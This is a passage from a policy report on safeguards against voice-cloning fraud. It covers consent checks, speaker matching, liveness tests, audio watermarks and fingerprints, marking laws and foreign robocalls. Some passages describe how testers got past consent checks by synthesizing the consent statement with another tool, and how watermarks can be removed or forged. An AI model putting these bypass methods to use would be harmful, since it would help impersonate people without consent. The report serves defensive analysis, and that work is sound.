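| Cloning one's own voice | Payment record, plus a consent check | Showing that the voice is the customer's matters more than learning the customer's name |
| Cloning someone else's voice | Identity document, plus a consent check | A single recording can do serious harm |
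| Reselling cloning | Business check, plus duties toward the reseller's own users | The voice provider cannot see who those users are |

Ready-made voices still need some control, because a fraudster posing as a bank's security department does not have to sound like anyone in particular. It is hard to decide how much speech a customer can generate before the provider must check who they are. The FCC has never defined a high-volume caller, and fraudsters could avoid a check by staying under any published limit. They could also divide the work among many small accounts, so a voice provider would have to look for accounts that share a payment card, an internet connection or a script.

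## How can a voice provider check that a speaker has consented?

A voice provider can take the customer's word that the speaker agreed, or it can seek evidence from the speaker. Most of the products that Consumer Reports tested in 2025 relied on the customer's word. Some companies have since tightened their checks, but a customer may be able to defeat any check that depends on hearing the speaker by using another company's product to imitate the speaker giving consent.

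### The Consumer Reports study

In March 2025, Consumer Reports published an assessment of six voice-cloning products. Its researchers picked products that were free or cheap and had a range of safeguards, so the results do not show how common weak checks are across the market. They tried to clone a colleague's voice with each product, using publicly available audio. They also read the companies' privacy policies and sent questions, which some companies did not answer.

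Four products, from ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify, easily cloned a voice. The companies only asked customers to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to clone it, according to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee.

Descript asked the customer to record a specific consent statement. This rules out existing recordings such as speeches, podcasts and voicemail greetings, because the speaker is unlikely to have said those exact words. Consumer Reports noted that a customer could still generate the statement with another cloning tool, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Other researchers had already done this in a test with politicians' voices that Michigan Public (2024) described. They got past the requirement at Descript, Invideo AI and Veed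 by using speech generated with products that didn't have it.

Resemble AI required customers to record the audio for their first clone live. When the researchers played a recording of their colleague instead, the product accepted it, but they did not find the resulting impersonation "compelling". That is probably why counts of the failures differ. NBC Miami reported that five of the six products had safeguards that were easy to bypass, while Consumer Reports criticized four for failing to take basic steps.

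A company can check a speaker's consent carefully and still do little to check its customers. Descript had one of the stronger consent checks but one of the weakest sign-up checks. It asked customers for no more than a name, an email address or both, as did Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify. ElevenLabs at least required a $5 payment for a custom clone, and Resemble AI required $1.

Resemble AI told NBC News that it had "robust safeguards" against deepfakes and impersonation. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports that ElevenLabs listed customer screening, a "voice CAPTCHA" and a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures, and was adding signed metadata to its audio. These measures did not stop the researchers from cloning the voice of their colleague, who was not a public figure. The $5 price suggests they used instant cloning, which the voice CAPTCHA probably did not cover at the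 time.

### What the companies do now

| Product | Consent check, March 2025 | Sign-up, March 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box or similar | Payment | Documentation describes a live voice check for all clones |
| Speechify | Ticked box or similar | Name, email or both | Verified consent for customers of its programming interface |
| PlayHT | Ticked box or similar | Name, email or both | Closed |
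| Lovo | Ticked box or similar | Name, email or both | Unclear |
| Descript | Spoken consent statement | Name, email or both | Unclear |
| Resemble AI | Live recording | Payment | Unclear |

ElevenLabs' pages differ on which voice clones include its voice captcha. The *Voice Cloning* page in its documentation states that both instant and professional clones do, but its safety page, as shown in June 2026, mentions technological verification only for professional clones. If the documentation is right, the check now covers instant cloning too.

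Speechify used to let customers of its programming interface send a name and an email address as evidence of consent. Since 23 September 2026 it has refused such requests and required customers to complete a "consent challenge" intended to prove that the speaker agreed (Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*). The change came less than two months after the Consumer Federation of America issued its draft complaint about the company. The timing does not show that the complaint caused the change, but the change supports the group's argument that a stronger check was technically and commercially feasible.

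The group had tested a different product, Speechify Studio, where customers clone voices on the website. Studio's consent form had a name field, and testers could enter any name, including a different one for each voice they cloned. The instructions for the programming interface do not mention Studio, so a customer whom Speechify refuses in one product might still be able to clone a voice through the other.

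PlayHT closed on 31 December 2025, after Meta bought the company behind it in July, according to *Top 7 PlayHT alternatives in 2026*, a marketing page from its competitor ElevenLabs. Lovo, Descript and Resemble AI may have changed their checks since the study.

### Taking the customer's word

Requiring users to tick a box confirming the speaker's consent stops people who had not realized they needed permission, but not people willing to lie. It also gives the voice provider a reason to close the account of someone who lied, and perhaps some protection in court.

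Lingo relied on its customer's word in much the same way for the fake Biden calls. A telephone company can check a customer's claim against numbering records, but no registry records who owns a voice. The voice provider's best source is the speaker, whom it has usually never dealt with and may have no way to reach.

This makes a false declaration harder to both prevent and discover. The owner of a spoofed number often finds out when strangers return the calls, but someone whose voice has been cloned may never hear the recording.

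### Asking the speaker to say so

A live recording requirement stops a customer from uploading a file found online. The customer can still pass by playing that file aloud, as the Resemble AI test showed, unless the software also checks what the person says.

A spoken consent statement adds that check. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) sets out a design in some detail. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, calls it a "voice consent gate", and it works in four steps:

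1. A language model writes two new sentences, about 20 words in all. One states that the speaker agrees to the use of their voice and names the cloning model. The other is about an everyday subject, such as the weather, and is there to supply a variety of speech sounds.
2. The speaker reads both into a microphone. The company recommends against accepting uploaded files.
3. Speech recognition software compares the words with the text.
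4. If they match, the cloning model uses the same recording as its sample of the voice.

The new sentences matter most because anyone who obtains a recording of a fixed statement can reuse it. The gate also clones the voice in the consent recording, so a customer cannot have one person consent and then clone someone else.

A reader who commented on the design noted that it could also hinder fraudsters who ask strangers for harmless-sounding voice recordings, because it is much harder to disguise the purpose of a sentence about voice cloning.

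Hugging Face acknowledges that a person could generate the consent sentences with another text-to-speech system. Descript can require a spoken consent statement from every customer, but the statement proves little if a less careful company will generate it in the speaker's voice. Caller ID had a similar problem before call signing, because a careful phone company could still receive calls with false numbers from less careful ones.

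### Matching the statement to the voice

Many customers want to clone a voice from recordings they already have, such as an hour of studio audio. The voice provider must then check that the person who gave consent is the person in those recordings. Software can do this by reducing the consent recording and the customer's audio to two sets of numbers that describe the speaker, then scoring how similar the sets are. If the score is above a threshold, the provider accepts the request.

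Suppose a voice provider receives a million cloning requests, and 0.5 percent of them, or 5,000, come from customers without the speaker's consent. Its consent-checking software wrongly accepts 1 percent of those requests, or 50, and wrongly refuses 1 percent of the 995,000 honest ones, or 9,950. About two-thirds of the refused requests are honest, so a refusal alone is a poor reason to ban a customer.

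The provider can change both numbers by moving the threshold. The error rates in this table are illustrative because voice providers do not appear to publish their own.

| Threshold | Wrongful requests accepted | Honest customers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 250 (5%) | 1,990 (0.2%) |
| Medium | 50 (1%) | 9,950 (1%) |
| Strict | 10 (0.2%) | 49,750 (5%) |

Moving from the loose threshold to the medium one prevents 200 wrongful clones but adds 7,960 refusals, about 40 for each clone prevented. Moving from medium to strict prevents only 40 more clones and adds another 39,800 refusals, almost 1,000 for each. A provider would choose the strict threshold if it considered only wrongful clones, and the loose one if it considered only lost sales.

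Letting people try again helps honest customers far more than dishonest ones. If every attempt were independent, allowing three attempts at the medium threshold would reduce honest refusals from 9,950 to about one and raise wrongful clones from 50 to about 150. Real attempts are not independent, because a customer with a poor microphone or a bad cold will probably keep failing. ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* advises customers to make the live recording sound similar to the audio they uploaded. Customers who use up their attempts can wait 24 hours or ask support to clear the failures.

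If staff spent ten minutes reviewing each of the 9,950 refusals, they would need about 1,660 hours, most of a working year for one person. A fraudster with a convincing story could also fool them.

The calculation assumes that dishonest customers submit a recording of the wrong person. A synthetic statement in the right voice is a much bigger problem, because matching software measures how similar two voices are, and cloning produces a similar voice. In the ZONOS3-Mini test, clones even outscored genuine recordings of the same people. If only 500 of the 5,000 dishonest customers used a synthetic statement that the software accepted, the medium threshold would let through 545 wrongful requests and the strict one 509. The choice of threshold would then hardly matter, and the voice provider would do better to work on recognizing synthetic speech.

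### Checking that the speech is live

A liveness check tries to establish that a person is speaking live, rather than playing a recording or synthetic audio. It therefore addresses the main weakness of both the consent statement and the speaker match. ElevenLabs' voice captcha is partly a liveness check. According to the company's documentation, the captcha can establish only that the customer "was present and actively participating", and cannot guarantee that the recording belongs to that customer.

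Liveness checks are also becoming less reliable. NBC Miami reported that detection software often struggles to tell real voices from synthetic ones. Brookman told the Senate subcommittee that current models can change one person's voice into another's in real time, so a speaker may respond correctly to a new prompt in someone else's voice. A liveness check would also accept a speaker who misunderstands what they are agreeing to or is being pressured.

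Voice providers can help one another detect synthetic speech by sharing samples of their own, which they can generate without limit. ElevenLabs has given more than 295 hours of its synthetic speech to Reality Defender, a deepfake detection company, where it now makes up about a fifth of the training data. If other providers did the same, each could train its consent check to recognize speech from the others. This would help less with open-weight models, which anyone can modify.

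### Blocking well-known voices

Some voice providers also compare each requested voice with a list of voices they refuse to clone. ElevenLabs calls these "No-Go Voices". An early description covered political figures, including those in US and UK elections, while the current version of *What are No-Go Voices?* refers more broadly to prominent public figures. The company's *An update on our preparation for elections* describes a list of hundreds of candidates, officials, other political figures and celebrities.

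A list like this needs no cooperation from the speaker, and it works even when the customer has a convincing consent statement. Speechify again relied on a promise, requiring customers to tick a box confirming that they were not submitting the voice of a celebrity or political figure, but the Consumer Federation of America's testers still cloned Biden's voice.

A provider could also protect private individuals by letting anyone register their own voice for blocking, but it would wrongly refuse more honest customers with each voice added. Suppose the list holds 500 voices and the software wrongly matches a customer to any given one once in 100,000 comparisons. A million honest requests would then involve 500 million comparisons and about 5,000 wrongful refusals. With 50,000 voices on the list, the error rate would have to be a hundred times lower to keep refusals at that level. An open register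 would also be a target for thieves because it would hold voice data on everyone who joined.

### Speakers who cannot give consent

Some people want a voice clone because they can no longer speak, so they cannot read a consent sentence aloud. Old recordings may be all that remains of their voice. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports that McAfee's chief technology officer counted giving these people a voice among the technology's main benefits. A provider that always required a live reading to match against the recordings would turn away some of the customers with the best reason to use cloning.

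It can avoid that by checking the person's agreement separately from the origin of the recordings. The customer could agree in writing or through a communication device, and a speech therapist or relative could confirm whose voice is on the recordings. Staff would have to handle these requests individually. Consumer Reports recommended that companies consider supervising cloning in general. Supervising millions of customers would be expensive, but it seems reasonable for this group.

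The dead cannot give fresh consent, so the provider has to decide who may consent on their behalf. A famous person may have an estate with documents. In November 2025 ElevenLabs opened a marketplace where advertisers can license famous voices, and Weatherbed (2025), in *ElevenLabs’ new AI marketplace lets brands use famous voices for ads*, described it as open only to a curated list of verified performers and rights owners. This small private register of voices works because the list is short and its members have paperwork. A widow who wants to hear her husband's voicemail voice again is not on such a list and has no paperwork. His children might object, and a support agent at a voice provider is badly placed to settle the dispute.

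### What the speaker agreed to

A professional voice actor's agreement to make recordings is not agreement to have their voice cloned. Pollock Cohen's *Voice Cloning Apps Make It Easy for Criminals to Steal Your Voice* (2025) describes a class action by voice actors against Lovo. A speaker match would not have helped these actors, because the recorded voices really were theirs and the dispute is about the purpose for which the recordings were used.

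Hugging Face's sample sentences mention the model and the generation of audio, but not the customer, the kind of content or an end date. A voice provider could add those details, although a written contract would be a better record of a complicated deal. ElevenLabs avoids much of the problem for professional clones by making the speaker the customer. According to its help page *Voice Cloning*, nobody may make a professional clone of another person, even with that person's consent. Instead, the speaker creates and verifies the clone in their own account and then shares it, as the software company Fora Soft (2026) explains, so the speaker at least knows that the clone exists and who has it.

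Parody may be lawful even though the speaker will usually refuse consent. In July 2024 Elon Musk shared a fake advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, and people argued over whether it was obvious satire or deception. The answer depends partly on how someone presents the recording, which a voice provider cannot see when it makes the clone. A provider that requires consent would refuse both satirists and deceivers. It could let reviewers make exceptions, but they would then be deciding which political jokes to allow.

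### When the speaker withdraws consent

A hosted voice provider can switch off a clone, as ElevenLabs already does with voices on its blocked list. This stops the customer from generating new speech, but not from using audio they have already downloaded. It may also breach a contract, for example if the customer paid for a year of advertisements in that voice. The provider should probably switch off the clone immediately if the speaker never agreed to it, and follow the contract if the speaker agreed and later changed their mind.

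The person withdrawing consent may not have an account, particularly if somebody cloned their voice without asking. They would need a way to contact the voice provider and show that the voice is theirs. The software that compares a consent statement with the training audio could also compare a new recording from the speaker with the existing clone. It would make the same kinds of error, so some people would be unable to remove their own voices, and an impostor might occasionally remove someone else's.

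Deleting the clone may also leave other copies of the voice. According to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, Consumer Reports found that some companies reserved the right to train on customers' recordings or share them with third parties, though some said their practices were more protective than their policies required. Deleting one customer's clone is much easier than removing a recording's influence from a trained model. When PlayHT closed, its customers lost access to their clones, but that does not establish what happened to the recordings used to make them.

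### Clones with no stored voice

Providers usually check consent when a customer creates a clone, and withdrawing consent usually means deleting the clone. Some models make both harder because they can imitate a voice directly from a few seconds of speech. The customer sends a recording with the text and the service doesn't need to keep anything, so there is no single moment of creation to check and no clone to delete.

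A hosted service could still require consent by issuing a code for each approved recording and refusing any request without a valid one. If a speaker withdrew consent, the service would cancel the code. But to stop customers from attaching a valid code to someone else's recording, the service would have to keep the approved recording, or a set of numbers describing the speaker, for comparison. Protecting speakers this way would require storing voice data that the service could otherwise avoid holding. The matching software would also probably make more mistakes with very short recordings, because they give it less speech to compare.

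Hugging Face's gate avoids the comparison by accepting only the consent recording as the voice sample. Its code is public, so a developer can add the gate to an open-weight model, but whoever runs the model can remove it.

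## Can synthetic speech carry a mark that others can trust?

A voice provider can hide a signal in the speech it sells, attach a signed record to the audio file, or keep records of what it generates and search them later. One version of a leading hidden signal survives the narrow frequency band of a telephone call, but another version does not. Each method can identify only speech from companies that use it, so none can show that a voice is human.

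Call signing identifies genuine calls. If every honest telephone company signed its calls and the signatures arrived, terminating providers could treat an unsigned call as suspicious. Marks on AI audio instead identify artificial speech. Speech without a mark might come from a person, from a tool that adds no mark, or from a recording that lost its mark on the way. A missing mark therefore would not show whether speech was human or synthetic, even if every large voice provider marked its output.

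Fraudsters also want their calls signed but their synthetic speech unmarked. Getting a signature requires an approved company's key or cooperation, while damaging audio to remove a mark requires no key.

### How software hides and finds a watermark

A watermark is a faint pattern that software adds to audio. Many recent systems use two neural networks, a generator and a detector. The generator takes the speech and a short string of bits and produces a quiet sound, which the software adds to the speech. The detector recovers the bits from the combined audio. Developers train the networks together and damage the audio between them with compression, noise and filtering, so that the generator learns to put the pattern where the detector can still find it. The training also penalizes patterns that people would hear.

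Meta's AudioSeal is a common example of audio watermarking. Its detector scores the audio frame by frame, so it can find a synthetic passage inside a longer recording. The watermark's 16-bit message can take 65,536 different values, enough to identify a voice provider but not each of its recordings.

Researchers usually report bit accuracy, the share of the message's bits that the detector recovers correctly. Random guessing scores about 50 percent, so a score near 50 means the message is lost. Finding that a mark is present is easier than reading it, because one wrong bit changes the message.

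### Compression, noise and re-recording

Ordinary compression does little harm to the best marks. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) marked 46 clips, 40 of them speech, and compressed them with MP3 and AAC. Across six settings, AudioSeal's main version kept 99.9 percent of its bits and Microsoft's WavMark kept all of them. Adding the AudioSeal mark costs about $4.90 of computing per 1,000 hours of audio, which is too little to be a good reason for leaving it out.

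The researchers also put marked recordings through 20 kinds of harsher damage, including louder noise, reverberation, short excerpts and simulated re-recording. They recovered AudioSeal's exact message from only 24 percent of these copies, compared with 98 percent in the gentler tests. No mark survived a change of pitch, tempo or speed.

Results also depend on which kinds of processing the developer prepared for. Neural codecs, which compress speech by having a neural network rebuild it, are a common cause of failure. Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, point out that existing marks fail under these codecs and under noise-removal software, both routine in storage and transmission. *KeyBound* (2026), which presents a design for marking speech, reports that bit accuracy after a neural codec fell from 98 percent to 54 percent when the developers left that codec out of the training. Juvela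 (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, got promising results against unfamiliar codecs by training on two that compress speech heavily. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) describes a partial alternative that places the mark in a neural codec's internal code and gets much of the benefit without such training.

Playing a recording aloud into a telephone re-records it, so a scam caller may damage a mark without trying. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reproduced nine marking schemes, tested them against 109 configurations of damage, including playback and re-recording, and found that none withstood all of them.

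False alarms are harder to measure. AudioSeal's detector flagged none of the 46 unmarked clips, but with so few clips the true false alarm rate could be as high as 7.7 percent. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent would take 3,688 unmarked clips with no false alarms. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) reports that AudioSeal, at its threshold, flags a large share of unmarked audio after processing by some codecs. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) recommends AudioSeal for filtering suspicious material but not as proof, partly because its scores do not correspond to a known probability of error.

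Some marks already in wide use are weaker. Resemble AI's open-source Chatterbox model adds the PerTh mark to every clip by default, according to *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026). PerTh carries no message, so a detector can find only its presence. In tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, the detector falsely detected a mark in 4.3 percent of checks on unmarked audio. After MP3 compression, it found the mark in only 83 percent of clips in the worst group.

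### What a telephone call does to a mark

A traditional telephone call carries 8,000 audio samples a second, which can represent frequencies only up to 4 kHz. Listeners can still follow the words, but any pattern above that limit is lost.

Kazempourradi and colleagues converted marked audio to 8,000 samples a second and back. AudioSeal's main version kept 99.9 percent of its bits, while the streaming version fell to 50.5 percent, which is chance. The main version puts most of its pattern below about 2 kHz, and the streaming version between about 4 and 6 kHz. Streaming is for audio that software produces as it goes, as a voice agent does. A narrowband call therefore erases the mark from the version that seems best suited to live calls.

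The conversion simplifies a telephone call, which also involves a codec, lost data and echo. *P2Mark* (2025) found that AudioSeal, WavMark and its own mark all performed poorly under white noise and under filters that remove high frequencies. The two studies used different filters and noise levels, so the 99.9 percent should not be taken as the survival rate on real calls.

*Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) ran a more realistic test of codecs, although its mark identifies live human callers, not synthetic speech. The table gives some of the results.

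| Codec | Marked speech detected | Unmarked or fake speech wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 19% |
| G.711, 64 kb/s | 98% | 19% |
| Opus, 96 kb/s | 97% | 20% |
| Opus, 48 kb/s | 8% | 50% |
| Speex, 16 kb/s | 6% | 1% |

The mark passed unharmed through G.711, the usual codec on landlines. With Opus at 48 kb/s, a common choice for internet calls, the detector accepted speech without a valid mark more often than speech with one. Mobile networks mostly use AMR and EVS, which neither group tested. A voice provider cannot know which of these codecs its audio will pass through, because the route depends on the telephone companies involved.

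### Signed records attached to the file

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, resembles call signing more closely. The company that makes a recording attaches a record of its origin, signed with a private key. The record includes a digest of the file, so anyone can check whether the audio has changed since. It can hold far more than 16 bits, so it has room for the name of the tool, the date and a statement about the speaker's consent.

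The record is also easy to lose. Re-encoding the file or uploading it to many platforms removes the record or leaves its digest no longer matching the file. A telephone call transmits sound, not a file, so the record never leaves the caller's computer. Upgrading older telephone links would preserve many call signatures, but it would not preserve this record.

C2PA makes lost records recoverable by using a watermark or a fingerprint in the audio to find a stored copy. In September 2026 the standard's list of approved methods had 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints. Payload size limits this approach too, because a store with more than 65,536 records cannot give each one its own AudioSeal message.

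Adei and colleagues suggest that their Sidecar system, designed to deliver call signatures outside the call itself, could carry any other information about a call. A pharmacy could use it to send a signed record of its synthetic voice, but a fraudster would not send one.

### Searching the provider's own records

A voice provider can also identify its own speech without adding a mark to it. It can compute a fingerprint of each clip, a compact description of the sound, and store it with the customer's account and the time. When an investigator submits a recording of a scam call, the provider looks for the closest match.

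Fingerprints did better than watermarks on the rougher audio tests. Kazempourradi and colleagues identified 67 percent of the same damaged copies with Chromaprint, an open-source fingerprint, and 24 percent from AudioSeal's message. The watermark helped mainly with telephone filtering and loud background sound, where Chromaprint was weaker. Compression, conversion to telephone sampling rates and moderate noise barely affected the fingerprints, and Chromaprint correctly placed every five-second excerpt. But it ranked the right recording first only 45 percent of the time after a simulated re-recording, and only 1 percent of the time after a pitch change of two semitones. Another open-source fingerprint, audfprint, ranked the right recording first for 85 percent of re-recordings.

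The collection in those tests held 6,350 recordings of music and human speech. A large voice provider would have to search millions of clips, and the number of wrong matches would grow with the number of clips. If the software made one wrong match per million comparisons, searching 10 million clips for a single recording would return about ten wrong matches. Acting on one of them could mean accusing an innocent customer.

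The provider also has the text its customers typed. It could transcribe the scam call and search its records for the wording, which survives a bad line better than any hidden signal. A 20-word sentence rarely recurs by accident, but several accounts may match because fraudsters share scripts. Comparing the text, the fingerprint and the time of the call would narrow the search considerably.

Such a search can happen only after the fraud, and only if someone recorded the call. The provider would have to store what its customers generate, including the private conversations of people who use a synthetic voice because they cannot speak. An investigator would also have to ask each voice provider in turn. The telephone industry solved a similar problem by giving one group the job of sending traceback requests, and voice providers could set up a similar shared contact. These searches can succeed,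 as when ElevenLabs found the account behind the fake Biden recording.

### Removing and faking marks

Wen and colleagues' results make it unwise to assume that a mark will survive deliberate removal. A public detector makes removal easier, because an attacker can check whether an attempt worked. Keeping the detector secret prevents that check, but then telephone companies and the public have to trust the voice provider to say whether speech carries the mark.

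Someone could also fake a mark, for example by adding an AI mark to a genuine recording of a politician and then dismissing the recording as a fake. They might instead copy a valid mark from one recording to another. *KeyBound* reduces that risk by tying the mark to the speech it was made for. Its detector accepted 4 percent of copied marks, compared with all of them when the developers removed the tie. Call signing similarly guards against copying by tying each token to one call.

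Marks can also mislead software meant to detect fake speech without relying on them. If its developers train it on marked synthetic speech and unmarked human speech, it may learn to look for the mark. *The Watermark Shortcut* describes how removing the mark then makes a fake look genuine, and adding one makes genuine speech look fake. Voice providers that share samples with detection companies, as ElevenLabs does, should therefore include unmarked ones.

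### How many scam calls could a mark expose?

Suppose 40 percent of scam calls with synthetic voices use services that add marks, and 70 percent of those marks survive the call. A detector could then flag 28 percent of all scam calls with synthetic voices (0.40 × 0.70). The 40 and 70 percent figures are illustrative, not measured.

Even a mark that always survived would raise the share of fraudsters' audio that the detector flags only to 40 percent. If fraudsters switched services until only 20 percent of their audio came from marked ones, the detector would flag 14 percent. The benefit therefore depends as much on how many services add marks, and how easily fraudsters can avoid those services, as on the quality of the mark.

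Legitimate calls can also carry marked synthetic voices. Suppose a telephone company checks a million calls, of which 1,000 are scams with synthetic voices and 20,000 are legitimate calls with marked synthetic voices, such as pharmacy reminders. At the same survival rate, the company would flag 280 scams and 14,000 legitimate calls. Wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of the other calls would add nearly 1,000. Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged calls would be scams, so blocking all flagged calls would be a serious mistake.

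A warning to the person answering makes more sense. Knowing that a voice is synthetic matters little on a call from a pharmacy, but it is decisive when the caller claims to be the listener's daughter. Giving that warning requires analyzing the call's audio, and telephone companies do not ordinarily listen to calls. Software on the listener's phone could do the analysis with fewer privacy concerns than if the company did it.

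### Authentication inside a live call

Researchers have also put marks into live speech to vouch for genuine callers. Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *CALLSHIELD*, designed a system for people who already know each other, or for a bank and its customers. The two parties agree on a secret key in advance, and both phones run the software. During the call:

1. The caller's phone hides a short signal in the caller's speech to start the process.
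2. The other phone hides a 128-bit challenge, half of it random, in the speech going back.
3. The caller's phone combines the challenge with the secret key and returns a 128-bit code.
4. The other phone does the same calculation. If the codes match, it accepts the caller and sends a confirmation.

A fraudster with a perfect clone of the daughter's voice cannot compute the code. A recording of an earlier call does not help either, because each call has a new challenge.

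The system works with narrowband audio and hides one bit in every 40 milliseconds of speech, or 25 bits a second. At the strength the researchers chose, the software read a 16-bit message perfectly only 67 percent of the time, even on clean audio. The system therefore expands each 128-bit message to 511 bits so that the receiving phone can correct up to 55 errors. Sending the challenge and the code takes about 42 seconds.

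On clean audio, 86 percent of attempts succeeded the first time. With up to two retries at greater strength, 99.2 percent succeeded on clean audio and at least 95 percent with simulated line faults. The process took 63 seconds on average, and the system never accepted a caller who lacked the key.

Those are good results, but the researchers used recorded telephone conversations and a simulated line with noise, echo, filtering and delay. They did not test live calls or the codecs that mobile networks use. The design also needs both people to talk, because hidden bits are hard to send during silence. A frightened mother who mostly listens may not speak for the 20 seconds her phone needs to send the challenge. A fraudster can also try to avoid the check by claiming to be on a borrowed phone. The family would have to agree beforehand to treat any unauthenticated call as suspicious, a rule that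 call signing cannot yet support across the whole network.

Hao and colleagues' system avoids the shared key. The caller's phone emits sound too high for people to hear, picks up its reflections from the moving mouth and jaw, and uses them to create a mark that matches the speech. An app on the other phone checks the match. The system accepted about 1 percent of fakes that were plain recordings or synthetic speech, but 30 to 37 percent when the researchers paired the fakes with the mouth movements of another person saying the same sentence. It also can't identify the speaker, since it only shows that someone is speaking.

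### Legal duties to mark or disclose

The European Union and California require companies to mark synthetic audio. California also requires some callers to disclose its use, and the FCC has proposed a similar nationwide rule.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Companies that offer systems for generating audio | Mark output so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
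| California AI Transparency Act | Companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users | Add a hidden disclosure and offer a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
| California robocall law | Callers who use recorded messages | Tell the person called if the voice is artificial | 1 January 2025 |
| FCC proposal, August 2024 | Callers who use AI-generated voices | Disclose it when asking for consent and at the start of each call | Only a proposal |

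The later European date comes from the Digital Omnibus, the amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. It does not name a technique or set a minimum score, so "robust" may or may not include surviving a telephone call. A provider whose mark disappears at telephone sampling rates might claim that making it survive is not feasible, but the results for AudioSeal's main version would weaken that claim.

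The EU's code of practice on marking is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, combined signed metadata with a hidden watermark and added fingerprints or logs where needed. These methods fail in different conditions, so combining them is sensible. Metadata holds the most information while the file is intact, a watermark may survive a call, and a log search does not depend on the customer leaving either mark in place.

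California's hidden disclosure must include the company, the system, the time of creation and a unique code, either directly or through a link. That is too much for a 16-bit mark, so a provider would need signed metadata or a mark that points to a stored record. Companies must also require their licensees to keep the disclosure, which would cover many resellers.

The FCC's proposal concerns what the caller tells the listener. A spoken disclosure survives any codec and needs no detector, but a fraudster will not make it. A disclosure rule would help against fraud mainly by giving regulators a simple violation to prove. It would also help people who want to know whether a lawful caller is a person or a voice agent.

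### A mark that records consent

None of these rules requires a mark to show whether the speaker agreed. A voice provider could grade its marks much as telephone companies grade calls:

| Level | What the voice provider would vouch for |
|---|---|
| A | It identified the customer, and the speaker passed a live consent check that matched the cloned voice |
| B | It identified the customer, who declared that the speaker had agreed |
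| C | It did not identify the customer or check consent, for example because a reseller sent the request |

Two bits are enough to store the level, but at the 92 percent bit accuracy that CallShield's mark reached on clean audio, both bits would be read correctly only about 85 percent of the time. A single error could turn a C into an A. Error correction would fix most mistakes but take up more of the payload.

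Forgery is a more basic obstacle. Anyone can use an open-source watermark generator to write an A. A digital signature would prevent that, but the kind that call tokens use is 512 bits long and would take 20 seconds of speech to send at CallShield's speed, even without error correction. *VocBulwark* (2026) describes a mark that holds 2,000 bits a second and keeps more than 98 percent of them after compression at 64 kb/s, which could carry a signature in about a quarter of a second. That compression keeps frequencies that a narrowband call drops, so the same speed may not be possible by telephone.

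Consent levels suit files better than calls, because a file can carry signed metadata, which has plenty of room for the level and is hard to forge. An advertising platform, for instance, could refuse a celebrity's voice unless the advertiser supplied a signed record at level A. The advertiser would then have a reason to keep the record intact, so a missing one would be a warning sign. Even a correct A would show only that the speaker agreed to the cloning, not that the message is honest, and the green checkmark on telephones has the same weakness.

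The levels would be useful only if someone checked them. Voice providers would grade their own customers, as telephone companies do, and an industry body modeled on the Governance Authority might be just as reluctant to punish false grades.

Outside testers would be better placed to check the levels providers assign. A tester can try to clone a volunteer's voice without going through the consent check and see what level the audio receives. Because the tester already knows what level is correct, the test doesn't need a register of voices. If a provider wrongly gave an A to 5 percent of such requests, 60 attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one error. The tests would have to be unannounced, since a provider that recognized the tester could check those requests more carefully. Consumer groups have already run similar tests, but a regulator or a funded laboratory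 would have to repeat them regularly and publish the error rates.

An auditor would also need to examine what happens when a speaker withdraws consent. A level stored in the audio stays at A in every copy customers have downloaded. If the mark held only a reference number, the provider could change the level in its own records, and anyone who looked up the number would see the current level. The provider would then learn who was checking which recording, so the lookup would need privacy rules.

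## What can be done about misuse from abroad?

Regulators can require checks on customers, consent and audio only from companies they can reach. Telephone regulators have the same problem with calls from overseas, so they regulate the domestic company that lets the call into the country. Blocking at the border sharply reduced spoofing of Italian mobile numbers, although many of the callers seem to have carried on with foreign numbers. Synthetic speech has no similar point of entry, and a fraudster running an open-weight model needs no company's help until they contact the victim.

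### Why foreign callers are hard to punish

In 2018 Congress extended the ban on deceptive caller ID to people abroad who call recipients in the United States. But a traceback often stops at the gateway provider that received the call from a foreign company, because the FCC has little power to make that company identify its customer.

Even if investigators identify a caller abroad, they need that country's police to act. Altwlkany and colleagues note that each country regulates robocalls differently and that the low chance of being caught attracts fraudsters. They report that international calls made up about 70 percent of fraud calls in Japan in 2024 and 80 percent in the first half of 2025. Text-to-speech and translation software also let fraudsters produce speech in a language they do not understand, which removes one of the few obstacles to working from abroad.

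### Binding the gateway provider

The FCC puts four main duties on the gateway provider:

- **Registration.** It may accept calls that show US numbers only from foreign companies listed in the Robocall Mitigation Database.
- **Signing.** It must sign unsigned calls that show a US number, normally at level C.
- **Vetting.** The KYUP rule covers the companies that hand it calls, "foreign or domestic".
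- **Blocking.** It must refuse calls from numbers on a Do Not Originate list, and traffic that the FCC has identified as illegal.

Registration lets the FCC penalize a foreign company without going through a foreign court. If the FCC removes the company from the database, no US gateway may accept its calls that show US numbers. On 8 December 2025 the FCC threatened to remove China Telecom Global and the Hong Kong units of China Unicom and China Mobile. It ordered them to correct their filings and to explain why keeping them in the database was not contrary to the public interest. *FCC First* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes this as the first time the agency had cited national security as a reason for removal.

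As in the domestic network, a removed company can try to hand its calls to a listed one, and the gateway provider's level C signature would not reveal this.

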